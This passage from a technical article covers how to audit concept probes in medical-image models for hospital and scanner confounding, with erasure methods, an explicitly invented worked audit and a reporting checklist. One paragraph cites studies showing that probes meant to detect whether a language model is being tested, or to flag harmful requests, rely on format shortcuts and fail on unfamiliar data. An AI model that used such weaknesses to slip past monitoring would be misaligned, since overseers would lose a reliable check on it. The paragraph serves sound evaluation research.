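These results undermine *amnesic probing*, a method that treats a drop in performance after an erasure as evidence that the model used the erased concept. Applying it here would lead to the wrong conclusion that all of these classifiers used the erased concept. An auditor of medical image models can check for this error by training a comparison classifier on images from a single hospital, where it can't learn an association between hospital and concept. If the erasure lowers this classifier's performance as much as the audited one's, the drop is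 not evidence that the audited classifier uses the hospital.

Kumar and colleagues also propose a *spuriousness score*, which doesn't require an erasure. It compares accuracy on the examples that go against the correlation, here the positives from B and the negatives from A:

score = |1 − (accuracy of the audited classifier) / (accuracy of the comparison classifier)|.

If the comparison classifier gets 90% of these tiles right and the audited one 63%, the score is 0.30.

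### What later methods can and cannot preserve

LEACE avoids one source of the problem by using average embeddings instead of a maximum-margin probe. But the difference between hospital averages still contains some of the concept if the concept is more common at one hospital. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which adds the requirement that the covariance between the embeddings and the task label stay the same.

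This can help a frozen classifier, whose weights detect the concept along a particular direction, but not a concept probe that the auditor retrains. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same directions, an unregularised linear probe retrained after either one will make the same predictions. In the two-coordinate example, mean projection, LEACE and SPLICE all leave only c − 0.6 s, so a retrained probe has an AUROC of 0.74 after any of them.

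He and colleagues instead modify LEACE to remove only the differences that remain within each class of the wanted label. They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as the concept and the presence of a chest tube as the unwanted attribute. Doctors treat pneumothorax with chest tubes, so 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. The table gives AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

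| Prediction | No erasure | LEACE | Within-class LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, within each diagnosis group | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the erasure. LEACE guarantees this result, so it is not evidence that the tube information is gone. On new patients with the same diagnosis, classifiers still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771.

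The linear pneumothorax probe's AUROC fell by 0.176. Losing the tube as a shortcut explains only part of this drop, because the AUROC also fell on images without tubes, from 0.886 to 0.808. Within-class LEACE kept it at 0.854 on those images. The small neural network lost little with either method, which suggests that LEACE left most of the pneumothorax information in the embeddings but made it harder for a linear probe to use.

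The tube is a treatment, and all the images came from one hospital, so this is an analogy for site erasure rather than a test of it. Each test fold also had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. Applying the method to hospitals would require enough positive and negative images from each hospital.

### Removing the site from brain-MRI models

In August 2026, Rahbar reported erasing site information from the activations of the frozen brain-MRI models in the probing study described earlier. At the last stage, INLP lowered the chance-corrected site score from 0.94 to 0.066, and ComBat lowered it to 0. Rahbar then trained classifiers on all sites but one and tested them on the remaining site, repeating this for every site.

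For sex, balanced accuracy was 0.580 without erasure, 0.626 after INLP and 0.616 after ComBat. For autism diagnosis, which is more closely tied to site, ComBat did better than INLP. Rahbar attributes this to ComBat preserving the diagnosis while it adjusts for site. Neither method gave a significant improvement at held-out sites. Rahbar argues that the averaged activations contain little clinical information, so removing site could not reveal much.

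The second task was segmentation, or labelling each part of the scan with the brain structure it belongs to. Rahbar trained a decoder on top of the frozen encoder, then deleted the site directions as new scans passed through the network. The score is *Dice*, which measures the overlap between predicted and reference regions from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

| Directions deleted | Dice at held-out sites |
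|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Site directions, last stage only | 0.84 |
| Site directions, all five stages | 0.18 |
| Random directions, the same number | 0.83 |

The damage varied greatly between regions. Dice fell from 0.892 to 0.788 for cerebral white matter, but from 0.884 to 0.040 for the thalamus and from 0.832 to 0.004 for the hippocampus.

Rahbar concludes that the directions encoding site also encode anatomy. This is plausible because brightness and contrast differ between tissues as well as between scanners. The decoder had worked well at sites it was not trained on, so losing a site shortcut probably did not cause the collapse.

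However, the random control matches only the number of deleted directions, not how much the activations vary along them. If the site directions account for much more of the variation than the random ones, deleting them changes the decoder's input far more, regardless of what they encode. A stronger control would delete other directions with the same total variance. Rahbar also trained the decoder on unedited activations. Retraining it on the edited ones would show whether the deletion removed the anatomical information or only left it in a form the original decoder could not use.

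This kind of decoder also receives activations directly from the earlier stages, so it may barely need those from the last stage. That could explain why erasing the site there left the score unchanged. An auditor who tested only the last stage would have concluded that erasing the site was harmless.

If site and anatomy share directions, changing the model may work better than deleting directions afterwards. Contrastive fine-tuning is one option. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small added component with strong image augmentation and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in pathology embeddings.

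### Sparse autoencoders and EXPOSE

SCALE, the steering method described earlier, used a sparse autoencoder to pick out concepts. The same kind of network may also help to separate site information from biology. In the version used by Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, an embedding z of 768 numbers becomes a list h of 3,840 features:

h = ReLU(W_e(z − b_d) + b_e), ẑ = W_d h + b_d,

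where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the matrices W and constants b are learned. Training minimises

‖ẑ − z‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing z from h. The second penalises the sum of the feature values, so the network uses few features at a time. Ideally, each feature then represents one thing, such as a cell type or a scanner's colour cast, and an auditor can switch off the features that represent technical effects.

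Witte and colleagues tested this on 8,141 small samples of prostate tissue, each scanned on two machines. They trained the autoencoder on aligned images from both scanners, then trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner from the features. They zeroed the features that most strongly indicated scanner B, then trained another linear classifier on scanner A's images to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The table shows AUROCs on test images from both scanners and from four other sets with different tissue or preparation.

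| Test images | Original embedding | All sparse features | 256 features masked | 3,500 features masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| Scanner B | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Different part of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| Very thin sections (1 µm) | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Very thick sections (10 µm) | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
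| Much longer staining | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |

The autoencoder alone raised the average AUROC across the two scanners from 0.684 to 0.693, and masking 256 features raised it only slightly further, to 0.696. The original classifier also did slightly better on scanner B than on scanner A, so there was no loss of accuracy between scanners for the masking to repair.

Masking 3,500 features raised the average across the other four sets from 0.614 to 0.622, although performance on very thin sections fell. Witte and colleagues chose 3,500 as the best setting using these same results, which makes the gain look larger than it would on new data.

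It is also doubtful that removing scanner information caused this gain. The team masked features in order, starting with those that most strongly indicated scanner B, so the 340 left at the end were those that most strongly indicated scanner A. All four extra sets came from scanner A, so testing on them could not reveal any harm from relying on these features. The gain may have come from less overfitting, since the classifier had 340 inputs instead of 3,840. Masking 3,500 random features before predicting relapse would test this, but the study used random masking only to check how strongly the features grouped images by scanner or by outcome.

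Witte and colleagues describe the scanner and relapse information as "partly disentangled". The features with the largest weights for predicting the scanner mostly had small weights for predicting relapse, and vice versa. Some scanner-linked features responded to the empty background, which suggests a technical signal. Others responded to the same tissue structures on both scanners. These may represent real tissue but respond more strongly on one machine, in which case masking them would remove biological information along with the scanner effect.

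Sparse features can also mix different kinds of biology. In *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) matched groups of sparse features to 52 cell types, using measurements of gene activity in the same tissue. When they chose the group that best correlated with each cell type, the 52 types matched only 34 to 43 different groups, depending on the model. Some groups correlated with several cell types that occur close together. Penalising this overlap raised the number of different groups to between 46 and 51, but it only selected purer groups from those available.

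An auditor with slides rescanned on a second scanner can check each feature before masking it. The first check compares the feature's value on the same tissue across the two scanners, and the second compares tissue with and without the concept on a single scanner. A feature that changes only with the scanner is reasonable to mask. If the feature also changes with the concept, masking it could lower the concept score even if the concept probe never relied on the scanner.

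## A complete audit of one concept, worked through with numbers

This audit tests the claim that immune-cell infiltration can be decoded from a pathology model's embeddings and that the model uses it to predict patient outcomes. Infiltration means immune cells have moved into the tumour, and in many cancers patients with more of it tend to live longer.

The hospitals, patients, models and results in this worked example are all invented.

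### Six invented hospitals

Each hospital supplies one slide from each of 200 patients with the same cancer. Two pathologists, who don't know which hospital a slide came from, label one tumour region on each slide as having high or low infiltration. The same two pathologists label every slide so that differences in labelling habits between hospitals don't affect the concept label.

| Hospital | Scanner | High infiltration | Low infiltration | Recurrence within five years |
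|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | 180 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | K | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 3 | K | 140 | 60 | 20% |
| 4 | L | 60 | 140 | 50% |
| 5 | L | 40 | 160 | 50% |
| 6 | L | 20 | 180 | 50% |

Infiltration and outcome both vary by hospital, as Howard and colleagues found for immune subtype and disease progression among TCGA breast-cancer patients. Cramér's V between infiltration and hospital is 0.62. A probe that used only the hospital, ranking patients by their hospital's infiltration rate, would have an AUROC of 0.84. An AUROC pooled across hospitals therefore has to exceed 0.84, rather than the chance level of 0.50, before it is evidence that the probe detects immune cells. Only 10% of the positive–negative pairs consist of two patients from the same hospital.

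### Choosing the tests before seeing the results

With this many possible tests, an auditor could run them all and report only the ones that came out well. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) address a related problem in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*. Of the more than 50 biomedical foundation models they examined, 31.4% came with no robustness tests at all, and 9.8% had tests on data from external sites. They recommend a predefined *robustness specification*, a list of the conditions that matter for a particular task. Their example for a system that writes MRI reports includes scanners from the top four vendors, variation in contrast and resolution, and common imaging artefacts.

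Their examples list conditions but don't set pass marks, which an audit also needs. The invented audit has these:

- The main test uses the final embedding, because the outcome classifier receives nothing else.
- The auditor trains an ordinary probe and a *weighted* one. In the weighted probe, each hospital's positive regions together count as much as its negative ones, so knowing the hospital doesn't help.
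- Within hospitals, the AUROC must be at least 0.70, and at least 0.10 higher than for an untrained copy or a summary of the region's colours.
- At hospitals absent from the probe's training data, the average AUROC must be at least 0.70.
- No more than 10% of regions may change class when their slides are rescanned.
- Patching in infiltrated tissue from the same hospital must lower the log-odds of recurrence by at least 0.30, and by more than changing the hospital does.

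### Three models, one set of slides

The auditor tests three models, X, Y and Z. X and Y have different encoders with the same architecture. Z has X's encoder with a different outcome classifier on top. All scores come from patients outside the probe's training data. The held-out, rescanning and within-hospital tests use the weighted probe.

| Invented result | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
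| Site probe, balanced accuracy (chance 0.17) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary infiltration probe, pooled AUROC | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Same probe, labels shuffled within hospitals | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Infiltration AUROC within hospitals | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Untrained copy, within hospitals | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Colour summary, within hospitals | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Infiltration AUROC at held-out hospitals | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
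| Rescanned regions that change class | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| Same-hospital patching, change in log-odds | −0.60 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Recurrence AUROC, pooled / within hospitals | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.68 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.54 |

The site probe can identify the hospital from all three models' embeddings, so it can't separate the good case from the bad one.

The pooled infiltration scores of 0.92 for X and 0.84 for Y would both look respectable in a paper, but only X's score shows that the embeddings contain something about infiltration that the hospital can't explain. Shuffling the labels within hospitals lowers X's score to 0.84. It doesn't lower Y's score, which is exactly what the hospital alone would give.

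The untrained copy and the colour summary should also be scored within hospitals. On that measure, Y's score of 0.53 is no better than either baseline. Y does beat their pooled AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.79, so an auditor who compared only pooled scores might conclude that training had taught Y's encoder about immune cells. For X, the pooled comparison understates the benefit of training, showing a gain of 0.12 over the untrained copy instead of the 0.26 found within hospitals.

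For the rescanning test, the auditor takes 20 slides from each hospital and scans them on the other type of scanner. The ordinary probe does badly even in X. It changes the class of 19 of the 120 regions (16%), and its average score shifts by about two-thirds of the gap between high and low infiltration at a single hospital. That is what we'd expect from a probe that could improve its training accuracy by detecting the hospital. The weighted probe's average score shifts by about a tenth of the gap, and only five regions change class. X's embeddings therefore did contain information about infiltration, but the ordinary probe mixed it with information about the scanner.

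Rescanning doesn't test the effect of staining, which may matter more. For all seven encoders compared in *HERO*, finding the matching piece of tissue was harder after a change of stain than after a change of scanner.

### Patching in tissue from the same hospital

The last test examines the outcome classifier. The auditor takes 120 low-infiltration slides from hospitals 4 to 6 and replaces the embeddings of a quarter of their tumour tiles with embeddings from another patient. The donor tiles contain a similar share of tumour cells. The table shows the average change in the log-odds of recurrence for each kind of donor.

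| Donor tiles (invented results) | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, low infiltration | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Same hospital, high infiltration | −0.62 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Hospitals 1 to 3, low infiltration | −0.10 | −0.55 | −0.58 |
| Hospitals 1 to 3, high infiltration | −0.71 | −0.57 | −0.64 |

An auditor who took infiltrated donors only from hospitals 1 to 3, where they are easiest to find, would see only the bottom row, and all three models would seem to use infiltration. The other rows show how the models differ. Subtracting the first row from the second gives an infiltration effect of −0.60 in X, enough to lower a 50% risk of recurrence to 35%. In Z the infiltration effect is −0.05, whereas changing only the hospital gives −0.57.

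Model X passes every test, which supports both parts of the claim for these hospitals and this cancer. The outcome classifier also responds slightly to the hospital (−0.08). The infiltration effect could partly come from other differences between the donor tiles, such as the amount of scar tissue.

**Model Y** fails both parts. Its infiltration probe and its outcome classifier both detect the hospital. A probe for tumour against normal tissue scores 0.96 within hospitals, so the test procedure works and the encoder captures some useful information. The auditor still can't say that Y's embeddings contain no information about infiltration, since a nonlinear probe or a larger dataset might find some. The auditor should conclude that the evidence offered for the claim reflected a site signature.

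**Model Z** is the mixed case. Infiltration is decodable from its embeddings, but its predictions depend mainly on the hospital. Z and X share an encoder, so their probe scores are identical and further probing couldn't distinguish them. Their pooled AUROCs for recurrence are also close, at 0.70 and 0.68. But within a hospital, Z predicts relapse barely better than chance, so a doctor who trusted it because it detects immune cells would be mistaken.

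For Z, the remedy is to retrain the outcome classifier on data in which hospital and recurrence are less closely linked, without replacing the encoder. For Y, retraining the classifier alone would probably not help, because the auditor found no usable infiltration signal for it to learn from.

### Immune cells in real survival models

*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) similarly asks whether a colorectal-cancer model would give the same patch of aggressive tumour a lower risk score if immune cells had infiltrated it. Singhal and Rai ran this kind of experiment on four breast-cancer survival models. They used their image generator to vary the number of immune cells, and substituted each generated image for one of the 16 tiles representing a patient.

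Of the six changes tested, altering the number of immune cells had the largest average effect on predicted five-year survival in every model. In PathLUPI, it changed the prediction by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for stain brightness. The model that ranked patients' survival most accurately, which was built on UNI2-h, may be closer to the mixed case, because immune cells and stain brightness had similar effects on its prediction (0.58 and 0.52 points).

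The comparison depends on how large a change in brightness we treat as equivalent to a given change in immune cells, and there is no natural way to choose. The effects are also absolute values, so a model that predicted lower survival with more immune cells would get the same score as one that predicted higher survival by the same amount.

### The same fault in language-model probes

Studies of language models from 2025 and 2026 report the same problem, with prompt format or data source as the confounder instead of the hospital. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined probes said to detect whether a model is being tested. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with ordinary chat requests, so format predicts the label. When Devbunova rewrote chat requests as benchmark questions, a probe trained on such data classed 94.5% of them as tests.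 A second probe, trained on all four combinations of format and purpose, classed 7.2% of them as tests. The second probe may also rely on a shortcut, because all its conversational test prompts came from one dataset, which also appeared in training. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for harmful requests were more than 98% accurate on familiar datasets, but one of them detected none of the harmful requests in an unfamiliar collection. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data, just as a colour summary can rival a pathology model.

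### How many patients, layers and seeds

The invented dataset has 600 positive and 600 negative patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) cites a rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it for estimating an AUROC. The pooled data meet this rule, but no single hospital's data do.

At hospital 1, with 180 positives and 20 negatives, an AUROC of about 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.10. An even split of the same 200 patients would give ±0.06. Averaging over all six hospitals narrows the interval to about ±0.03, so X's 0.82 is clearly above the pass mark and Y's 0.53 (±0.04) is compatible with chance. Riley and colleagues recommend calculating the sample size needed for a chosen interval width instead of relying on the rule of thumb. For a site audit, that calculation should use the number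 of patients in each hospital's smaller class.

Having many image patches does not make up for having few patients. One experiment in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) varies the association between tumour and hospital in four steps, from none to complete. Each training set has 2,400 patches, but these come from only 12 slides, with 200 patches each. Confidence intervals should therefore be computed by resampling patients. For activation patching, this means resampling both donor and recipient patients.

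An auditor who probes several layers should report the results for all of them. In X, the within-hospital AUROC is 0.64, 0.75, 0.81 and 0.82 at four successive depths. Choosing the best layer by its performance on the test patients would inflate the result, so the specification names one layer in advance.

The audit should also repeat every step that involves chance, including the split of patients, the random weights of untrained copies and the choice of reference images for a CAV. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random reference images. The variance of TCAV scores often doesn't fall in the same way, because each image counts only as a yes or a no and images near the borderline keep flipping. The paper therefore recommends a large N for a stable direction,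 but an average over several runs for a stable TCAV score.

Using more reference images won't remove the hospital's influence from a CAV. In the invented data, hospitals 1 to 3 supply 80% of infiltrated regions but only 50% of randomly chosen ones, and that imbalance stays the same however many images are sampled.

### Correcting for many concepts

Suppose the auditor tests 20 concepts instead of one. If none is decodable and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass at the usual 5% level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a case of this error, in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish.

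The paper recommends comparing a trained network with many randomised copies. If B copies are tested and m of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1).

In one of its experiments, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of the language model BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model.

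With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. This is below the 0.05 threshold for testing one concept, but not low enough for testing 20. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests divides 0.05 by 20, and reaching the resulting threshold of 0.0025 takes at least 399 copies. Controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those reported, is less strict. Howard and colleagues took this approach for their 58 features. Shuffling labels within hospitals takes much less computation than running hundreds of untrained networks, though it tests a different explanation.

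Corrections of this kind guard only against chance results. Y's pooled score of 0.84 would remain significant after any of them, because infiltration and hospital really are associated in these data.

### What each control rules out

Few auditors will have the data for every test. A missing test doesn't invalidate the others, but it limits what the auditor can claim.

| Control | False conclusion it rules out | Data it needs | If it cannot be run |
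|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-by-site table | A pooled AUROC of 0.84 must reflect the concept | Hospital and concept label for every patient | Do not interpret pooled scores |
| Site probe | The embeddings contain no site signal | Several patients from each hospital | Assume that the site is decodable |
| Untrained copy | Training made the concept decodable | The architecture, with random weights | Do not credit training |
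| Raw-input probe | The concept is decodable only because of the network | Images exactly as the model receives them | Do not credit the network |
| Labels shuffled within hospitals | Beating fully shuffled labels proves that the concept is encoded | Both classes at several hospitals | The site may explain the whole score |
| Within-hospital AUROC | The pooled score measures how well the probe detects the concept | Both classes at several hospitals | Claim only that concept or site is decodable |
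| Held-out hospitals | The probe will work elsewhere | Several hospitals, with both classes at those held out | Limit the claim to the hospitals tested |
| Rescanned slides | The probe ignores the scanner | The same slides on two or more scanners | Do not reuse a cut-off on a new scanner |
| Same-hospital patching | The prediction uses the concept because a probe can decode it | Access to activations, and donors of both classes from one hospital | Claim that the concept is decodable, not that the model uses it |

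If no hospital has both classes, as in the first COVID-19 datasets, the auditor should collect more images before making any claim about the concept.

### A minimum reporting list

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state their comparison models, their uncertainty and the scope of their claim. For a concept in a medical image model, a reader needs at least the following:

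- the exact claim, separating "decodable" from "used", with the model version, layer and outcome classifier;
- the definition of the concept, who labelled it, and whether they knew the hospital;
- the number of patients in each combination of concept and hospital, including empty ones, with scanner and stain where known;
- how the auditor split patients and hospitals, and how many splits and seeds the results cover;
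- the AUROC at each hospital, with confidence intervals based on patients;
- scores for the untrained copy, the raw input and the within-hospital shuffle, on the same patients;
- site-probe accuracy, from a new probe after any correction to the images or embeddings;
- the average shift on rescanned slides and the share of regions that change class;
- the hospitals of patching donors and recipients, with results for all four combinations of concept and site;
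- the number of concepts, layers and probes tried, and the correction applied;
- the specification, its date, any departures from it and any tests the auditor could not run.
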